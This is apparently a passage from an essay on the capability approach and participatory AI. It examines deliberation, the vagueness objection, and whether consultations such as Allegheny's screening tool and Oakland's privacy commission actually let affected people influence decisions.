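Bondi and colleagues' main example is vTaiwan, a public consultation process that the Taiwanese government has used to inform policy. Participants vote on short statements on an online platform called Pol.is, and organisers look for statements that otherwise opposed groups both support. The aim is to base legislation on this common ground instead of choosing between two hostile sides. They report no results from vTaiwan, so their example shows that organisations have tried this kind of deliberation on public policy, but not that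 it protects minorities or produces good weights.

It may not protect them. Every group on the estate would probably support the statement "everyone should have a dry flat", but "nobody should have to move without a hearing" might win support only from the few tenants who expect to need one. If the organisers keep only the popular statements, the minority may lose its most important demand because nobody else shares it. A search for consensus can then end much as the vote on the factory did.

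Requiring every group to agree would prevent this, but it would give everyone a veto, including homeowners who object to a hostel on their street. The homeowners and the factory's neighbours are both minorities who dislike what the majority wants to build, but pollution may push the neighbours below a minimum level of health, whereas the homeowners will probably stay above every threshold. Deliberation therefore works better alongside thresholds, with a veto only for people whom a decision would push below one.

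Bondi and colleagues accept that deliberation may fail, and say the project may then have to end. This is sensible for a research project that hasn't begun, since little would be lost. On the estate, ending the project would return 120 people to poor health, so the council can't treat it as the neutral option. Someone who prefers the old arrangement could also get it back just by refusing to agree.

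It would be better to decide before the discussion what will happen if it fails. The council could promise a hearing to anyone who would otherwise fall below the threshold for control, and let an elected tenants' committee settle the rest by majority vote. Majority voting is much less objectionable when nobody can lose a basic entitlement by it. The committee would publish its weights and the losing side's reasons, and reconsider the decision after a year.

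### The charge of vagueness

To critics, the need for all these decisions shows that the capability approach is too vague to use. They make four separate complaints:

- It has no agreed list of capabilities.
- It has no agreed way of measuring them.
- It has no rule for conflicts between them.
- It doesn't say who has a duty to act.

The complaint about the list is old. In *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter of her book on the capability approach, Robeyns names the economists Robert Sugden and John Roemer among those who made it in the 1990s. It was also Nussbaum's main criticism of Sen.

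Robeyns replies that critics often confuse the general approach with the particular theories and projects that people build on it. No single list of capabilities could suit both a poverty survey and the design of a school curriculum, so the general approach shouldn't contain one.

This is a good defence of the approach, but a project team still has to produce a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Morten Byskov has found at least 14 methods of selecting capabilities in the literature, and two teams could follow respectable methods and end up with different lists. Robeyns has therefore proposed that researchers state their list openly, explain how they chose it, and draw up an ideal list before cutting it down to what they can measure. A reader can then see whether a capability is missing because nobody valued it or because nobody had the data.

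Some of the vagueness comes from Sen's description of capabilities as what people "have reason to value". Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko distinguish three readings of this phrase, and the council would treat a tenant who doesn't care about hearings very differently depending on which it adopted. If the phrase means what she has concluded is valuable, losing hearings hardly matters. If it means what she *would* value after proper reflection or public discussion, the council has to find out whether talking to a neighbour who won an appeal would change her mind. If it means what is objectively valuable, the loss counts whatever she thinks. A team that uses the phrase should say which reading it intends.

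In writing about AI, the charge of vagueness is usually about the phrase "AI for social good". Eirini Malliaraki, whom Bondi and colleagues cite, argues that the field can't develop real expertise while it is unclear which values its members hold or what would count as progress. PACT partly addresses this problem, because each community says what it values. But if every community has its own definition of social good, it is still hard to tell whether the field is improving. The complaint about lists also appears in the work on AI agents and human power described earlier.

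Sen's answer to the complaint about measurement is weaker. He argues that good data on some basic capabilities, such as health, already exist even for many poor countries, and that researchers will collect more once they treat capabilities as a priority. He adds that income figures also contain considerable errors, despite looking precise. These are fair points about comparing countries, but they don't help the council much, because no statistical office records whether the council's tenants could contest a decision.

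According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pogge asks, among other things, how to weigh capabilities against each other and against other concerns when they conflict, who should pay for improving them, and what to do about deprivations that nobody can remedy, such as blindness. He concludes that neither Sen nor Nussbaum has shown that the capability approach can supply a workable public criterion of justice.

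Sen's main reply is that he meant the approach only as a way of evaluating people's freedom, not as a theory of justice. This concedes Pogge's point and does not help an assessor who must reach a verdict. Sen's defence of incomplete rankings is more useful. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. They would disagree about giving up one unit of health for three of literacy, because the three units of literacy are worth 1.5 units of health to the first person and 0.75 to the third.

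The council could use the same method. If we ignore affiliation, which barely changed, the software is an improvement for anyone who values a point of control at less than one and a half times a point of health. If the residents all put that ratio between a half and one and a quarter, they all favour the software and don't need to agree on an exact weight. If some put it at two, the council has no agreed verdict and should say so.

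Rankings can be informative even when they are incomplete. According to the United Nations' 2010 figures, income per person was $4,002 in the Philippines and $9,812 in South Africa. But life expectancy was 72.3 years in the Philippines and 52 in South Africa, and adults averaged 8.7 years of schooling in the Philippines and 8.2 in South Africa. With less than half the income, the Philippines therefore ranked higher on life expectancy and schooling together, however the two are weighted.

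But this verdict depends on the list. If income counts as a third dimension, as it does in the Human Development Index, each country is ahead in something and the comparison again needs weights. As the list gets longer, there are fewer cases in which one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. Someone who wants to block a decision can often do so by adding a capability that the decision would reduce.

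*The importance of incompleteness* makes a broader case for allowing gaps in rankings, in social choice and in theories of justice. Pogge agrees with Sen that an account of advantage may leave some pairs unranked, but he objects that a criterion of justice has to rank enough of them for people to choose between institutions, and that Sen hasn't shown that his would. Allowing incomplete rankings therefore answers critics who demand a complete formula, but only partly answers Pogge.

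Nussbaum's thresholds answer more of the complaint about conflicts. They rule out some trade-offs, such as sacrificing a minority's health for a factory, and the council can use them to decide which losses to prevent first. They fail in cases like the estate, where every option may leave somebody below a threshold, and they give no guidance about people who are above every threshold.

Anderson replies to Pogge that only an objective measure, such as capability, can provide a public criterion of justice. This is an effective argument against measuring happiness, but not against measuring resources, as Pogge does, since income is objective too. She has a separate argument against resources. Her own standard of equal citizenship is more helpful to the council. Under that standard the hearings are especially important, because tenants without them are at their landlord's mercy.

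Defenders of the capability approach can also point out that statistical fairness measures depend on value choices. Someone has to decide which groups to compare, which outcome to count, whether wrongly refusing a loan is worse than wrongly granting one, and which measure to follow when they conflict. Officials chose the threshold in the American four-fifths rule, much as the estate's residents chose theirs.

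This is a good reply to the claim that statistics are neutral and capabilities are not. But once people have made these choices, an outsider can still check an approval rate more easily than a tenant's control over her home.

None of these replies addresses the complaint about duties. Nussbaum assigns the main duty to governments, but Robeyns objects that some governments cause the injustice in question, and that people also improve each other's capabilities without the state. Robeyns describes several other ways to assign responsibility. Pogge has stressed who helped to cause an injustice, while the philosopher Onora O'Neill has stressed who has the power to remedy it. Monique Deveaux emphasises the agency of poor people, whose aims may differ from those of the people who want to help them.

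Robeyns leaves the choice to each particular theory, so the complaint accurately describes the general approach. On the estate, the duty is easy to assign because the council caused the loss of control and can reverse it. Assigning duties is harder when a company's software, a hospital's budget and a government's law each contribute to a loss. A project team then has to divide the duties itself before it can promise anybody a minimum.

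## Testing whether participation affected decisions

The council could hold every discussion it promised the estate's residents and then ignore what they said. Suppose it invites tenants to three evening meetings about the software and publishes a report saying that residents helped shape the programme. But officials had decided before the first meeting to buy the software and abolish the hearings, and they do both. This is tokenistic participation, which is consultation that lends a project legitimacy without giving participants influence over its decisions. The tenants may end up worse off than if nobody had asked them, because officials can tell anyone who complains that residents have had their say.

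### The charge

Town planners were criticized for inviting participation without sharing power long before AI researchers were. In 1969, during urban renewal in American cities, Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder" that ranks forms of citizen participation by how much power citizens get. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, quote her warning that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". They also cite a colonial precedent from the 1920s, when British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which let them present imperial rule as something local people took part in.

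An open invitation doesn't solve the problem, according to Birhane and colleagues. The people it misses are usually the worst off, such as those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. Others may attend but never speak or vote.

Even people who run a project themselves can lose control of its results. In Masakhane, an online community for research on African languages, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised their own work, voting on meeting agendas and moving freely between roles. One project produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. But a company with more data and computing power could build the results into a product and keep the profits. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days. They kept the recordings away from companies so that outsiders wouldn't shape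 the language's future.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing". They point out that AI already depends on participation as *work*, since people label images, solve reCAPTCHA puzzles and supply traffic data to Google Maps, often unpaid and without realising it. Participation as *consultation* happens in short projects, without a lasting commitment to the people consulted. For example, when a city requires workshops before approving a building project, the experts may hold them and ignore what people say. Participation as *justice* means a long partnership that benefits both sides.

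They doubt that companies will manage such partnerships, mainly because a software company grows by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, while a consultation covers only the place where it happened. If the maker of the employment agency's interview tool consults jobseekers in one town and then sells the tool in forty, it must either pay for thirty-nine more consultations or skip them.

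Maas and Moreno Inglés make a more political argument in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), as summarised by Pandey and Saxena in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). They argue that participation has no "teeth", meaning that participants can't enforce anything. As long as developers decide whom to include, their power remains arbitrary, however democratic the workshop looks. Such developers dominate participants, on the republican account of domination, even when they happen to listen. Maas and Moreno Inglés want legal arrangements that bind developers, as well as other forms of ownership. *Participatory AI* (2025) likewise calls for communities to own AI tools, and its idea of ownership includes both the right to make decisions and a claim on the value that comes from a community's data and expertise.

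*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) criticizes the many projects that assume an AI system will be built, because their participants can comment only on the details. It argues that people should agree on who is accountable to whom before anyone starts to build.

### Whether the charge applies to capability-based projects

These critics discuss participation in general and don't single out capability-based projects. Birhane and colleagues mention PACT only as an example of participatory AI for social good. Few capability-based projects have reached the stage where they could ignore participants' input, since most of the work consists of frameworks, workshops, small studies and plans.

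But such projects have their own weaknesses. "The community chose these capabilities" is a much stronger claim than "we tested the product on users", so it is more useful to a team that needs legitimacy. Researchers also translate what people say into capability statements, and whoever controls the wording can steer the result. If tenants say they want hearings and the council writes down "being able to give feedback", an online form will satisfy the written statement.

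*CARE* and the Barcelona simulation relied on researchers, charities and academics. A critic could call this paternalistic, but it isn't tokenistic, because neither paper claims that the people affected made the decisions. PACT's rule that community representatives can end a project answers much of the charge of tokenism in principle, but Bondi and colleagues report no case in which a community used this power.

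The capability approach offers a clear way to state the criticism that people can participate without being able to affect decisions. It treats attending a meeting as a functioning and being able to change the outcome as a capability. An organiser can count who attended, but that count doesn't measure whether they could change the outcome.

### How often participants influence anything

In the best-known survey, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only 8 let them comment on the model itself, for example on its features or decision threshold. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did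 so only once. Just 3 of the 80 kept community members involved throughout.

Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, built a public database of 131 participatory AI projects from around the world and recorded the stages at which people took part. The two surveys give these figures on the most important decisions:

| Decision | 80 papers (2023) | 131 projects (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What problem to work on | 8 (10%) aimed to let people shape the system's scope and purpose | 85 (65%) record participation in defining the problem |
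| Whether or how to deploy | No separate count | 33 (25%) record participation in deployment |
| Whether to stop, or not use AI at all | 0 | No count |

The rise from 10 to 65 per cent doesn't show that practice improved. Mushkani included only projects whose public documents described some way for participants to influence decisions, so the database leaves out many of the projects that critics complain about. It also relies on what organisations publish, and the search was mainly in English and German. Even in this favourable sample, only a quarter of the projects record participation in deployment, and Mushkani classes only 3 as co-governance. The entries record where people took part, but not which decisions changed as a result.

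The zero in the table also needs careful interpretation, because Delgado and colleagues looked for papers about designing AI systems. A team that participants had persuaded to drop AI would probably have had no such paper to write. The interviews are better evidence on this point. Researchers in companies, universities and government said that often only *how* to deploy a system was open to discussion, because their organisations had already decided to deploy it. Mushkani's database can't supply the missing evidence, because it gives an end date for only 29 projects.

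The evidence is even thinner for newer systems. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on agentic AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal in fields such as disaster response and public health. Two language models classified each paper from its title and abstract, and one of the researchers independently classified 50 of them. 82 papers named no place, and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. Only 28 reported any deployment or small test, and 5 of those were field deployments.

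Nemkova and colleagues didn't record participation, so their survey can't show how many projects gave people influence. But a team that doesn't know where its system will operate can hardly have asked the people there whether they want it. Some teams may have known the place but left it out of the abstract. The omission was most common in papers on institutions and social policy, where local law and politics matter most. None of these 47 papers named a particular place.

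### What official records leave out

Pandey and Saxena try to explain why agencies keep consulting people without changing much. They studied 22 documents about three public systems in the United States, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and annual reports. Their explanation, which they call the *legibility trap*, draws on the political scientist James Scott's work on how states simplify what they govern. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories for its records before it meets anyone. It can record the number of meetings or the main themes of the feedback, but an objection to building the system at all fits none of the categories, so it tends to be left out of the record.

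Their best example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, it has given families a risk score when someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child maltreatment. The county's published answers to common questions describe community engagement as a priority and mention six meetings about the project. Another document lists the outside "stakeholders" as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents shows an affected family taking part. People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families. But the documents don't record anyone considering whether signs of poverty should raise a family's score, although affected families had told other researchers that they objected to this.

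The Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. In September 2020 the campaigner Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it, but the council still extended the contract. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police use new surveillance technology. However, the police can bypass these requirements in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

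The Allegheny evidence is fairly strong because it comes from the county's own documents. The Detroit evidence is weaker because Pandey and Saxena rely on a local radio station's report of the meeting, which can't show what the council's official record left out. They also chose the three cases to illustrate different versions of the trap, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common it is.

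Pandey and Saxena argue that better workshops can't free participants from the trap, and that participants need legal power from outside the institution. The Scandinavian workers who helped design workplace technology in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, had the backing of trade unions. Pandey and Saxena say that a single public system made accountable by good design methods alone would refute their argument, and that they found none. Their failure to find one is weak support, because few projects in Delgado and colleagues' survey kept participants involved to the end.

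### In defence of limited consultation

Some researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended brief consultation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but thought this was better than nothing. This is sometimes true, since a blind jobseeker can point out that a test doesn't work with her screen reader even if she has no vote on the contract.

Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, for instance when it replaces something more serious. Both sides can be right, because the value of a session depends on what the organisers do with it. An agency that uses the two hours to repair its test has done useful research. If it then tells a regulator that disabled people approved the tool, it is claiming consent that nobody gave. A team that can manage only brief consultation should describe it only as user research.

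The same interviewee thought that full participation would mean people coming into the office to make every decision, until they had no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues rightly call this a straw man, but the milder worry that participation demands too much of people is serious. Birhane and colleagues note that participants have to learn a good deal about a system before they can judge it. Petty, after years of campaigning in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted".

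Petty's exhaustion is an odd reason to give people less power, though. She had to keep campaigning partly because nobody was obliged to act on what she said. A panel that controlled a few large decisions, such as whether to launch a system and whether to renew the contract, would need much less of its members' time. If ten tenants met four times a year, with two hours of reading before each two-hour meeting, they would spend 160 hours in total. Paying them £20 an hour would cost £3,200 a year, which a council that can afford the software can probably afford too.

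A harder objection is that the participants may have no mandate. When project leaders pick the participants, as they did in 74 of the 80 projects, it is unclear whom those people represent. Some projects use stand-ins, such as teachers who play the part of children or employees who share a background with the intended users. Giving ten such people a veto over a service for thousands could be less democratic than leaving the decision to an elected council. Birhane and colleagues partly agree, arguing that participation run by private bodies can't replace democratic politics, especially on matters such as law enforcement.

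In Detroit, a councillor who supported facial recognition said that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena complain that the council treated Petty's argument about racial surveillance as one more preference that it could outweigh. But the councillors had been elected and Petty hadn't, and people can lose a vote even when their participation was real. An elected body may overrule people but owes them a reason, so Petty's better complaint is that the council, by Pandey and Saxena's account, never answered her argument.

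The objection gives private companies no help, because a company that builds an interview tool has no mandate from jobseekers either.

### Six checks

These disputes suggest what an outsider, such as a journalist, funder or tenants' group, should ask for:

| Check | What to ask for | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that changed | The plans from before and after the consultation, and who asked for the change | A new label on a button, when people had objected to the whole system |
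| A record of rejected advice | Each rejected proposal, with the reason and who rejected it | A summary of "key themes" |
| Power to stop | The written rule on who can stop the project, and when | A promise to listen |
| Payment | The rate, and whether it covers reading, travel and childcare | Thanks in the final report |
| A budget after launch | A sum of money and a named person to deal with complaints | Whatever remains of the research grant |
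| A return visit | A date for taking the results back to participants, including any who left | A survey of current users |

Checking whether a plan changed after residents took part can mislead in both directions. A council might drop a feature to save money and then credit the residents, which is why it helps to know the earlier plan. A plan may also stay the same because residents approved of it. Whether residents could stop the project is better evidence of their influence, because they can have that power without ever using it. Gandhi, similarly, had the option to eat when he fasted.

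A record of rejected advice would have made the biggest difference in Allegheny, where it could have shown the objection about poverty alongside the county's answer. Such a record should also show when participants had no preference. For Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), Montréal residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of an image generator, one of which Mushkani had adjusted to fit community preferences. In 2,100 comparisons, residents favoured the adjusted version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. By leaving out the neutral answers, an organiser could truthfully report that residents preferred the adjusted version by seven to three, but this would hide that they had no preference in more than half of the comparisons. Mushkani reports the neutral answers and proposes that cities keep "disagreement logs".

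Payment, a later budget and a return visit don't prove that participants had influence, because a company can pay people generously and ignore everything they say. But without payment, only people with time and money to spare can use whatever influence the project offers. The later budget matters because many faults appear after launch, when the designers have moved on. A return visit also gives people a chance to change their minds. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees, who had built a model of people's preferences about allocating resources, found that many of them had changed their priorities by the end of the process.

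Passing the three checks on money and follow-up can't make up for failing the three on decisions, so a project shouldn't get a score out of six. If it can't show a changed decision, a refusal with reasons, or a power for participants to stop the project, an outsider has no evidence that participation affected anything.

### Oakland's privacy commission

Oakland, California, is Pandey and Saxena's third case and the one they regard as a partial success. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, city departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The Oakland case isn't a capability-based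 project, but its public documents are detailed enough for an outsider to apply the checks.

Oakland does best on **power to stop**. A department can't go ahead if the council does nothing, so the burden of proof falls on the department. The council holds what Pandey and Saxena describe as a binding power to refuse. The wording they quote requires councillors to consider the commission's advice but not to follow it. This arrangement is defensible because councillors have a mandate that the commissioners lack. Pandey and Saxena also mention that the ordinance has an emergency exception, which campaigners criticised as a way round it.

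The evidence for a **decision that changed** is mixed. Residents' campaigning changed the rules for every later purchase, which is more than most participatory projects achieve. But Pandey and Saxena name no purchase that the council refused or altered on the commission's advice, so it is unclear how much difference the commission makes in practice.

The record of rejected advice is also incomplete. The commission publishes its minutes, so an outsider can compare its recommendations with the council's decisions. But the ordinance requires the council to make only a general finding about costs and benefits, which councillors could do without answering a specific objection.

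The commission fails on **payment** and on a **budget after launch**, at least as Pandey and Saxena describe it. Its nine members are volunteers with no full-time staff to get information from city departments. In 2021 a campaign group, Secure Justice, went to court over the dispute, claiming that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for.

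The city has to report every year on the technology it uses, so there is some follow-up. But these reports go to officials and councillors, and nothing in Pandey and Saxena's account suggests that anybody goes back to the neighbourhoods under surveillance to ask what has changed.

Oakland therefore has strong rules and too little money to enforce them. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed similar laws. Other jurisdictions that copy Oakland's law should pay their commissioners and hire at least one person to work for them.

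### ECNL's three conditions

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) developed a framework for involving people in AI projects between 2022 and 2025, together with an organisation called SocietyInside and more than 300 individuals and groups. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* gives three conditions:

1. The project has a shared purpose that goes beyond the developer's interests and reflects the needs of affected communities and the public.
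2. The process is inclusive and fair, and starts early enough for people to influence decisions.
3. The engagement has a visible impact, so organisers report back to participants and the contributions clearly shape the outcome.

The third condition largely overlaps with the checks on changed decisions and rejected advice. But the conditions don't include a power to stop the project or cover funding after launch. A city could meet all three and still keep the final say over everything, which Maas and Moreno Inglés would regard as the original problem.

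The six checks don't cover who took part, but ECNL's second condition does. The council could pass all six with a well-paid panel of homeowners who don't live near the estate. An outsider should also ask who chose the participants, when they joined, and which affected groups were missing. ECNL's first condition is harder to check from outside, since any developer can claim a public purpose. A developer's written agreement to stop if the community says no is some evidence that the claim is sincere.

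ECNL tried the framework with the social media company Discord, on tools for teenagers' safety, and with the city of Amsterdam, on "scan bikes" that use image recognition in public spaces. It reports that citizens' involvement in Amsterdam led to "concrete system changes" and greater trust in the city. But it doesn't say what the changes were, and it helped run the process it describes. Amsterdam could settle the matter by publishing its plans from before and after the consultation. If the plans differ on something citizens cared about, and no law forced the city to listen, Amsterdam would be a first candidate for the counterexample that Pandey and Saxena couldn't find.
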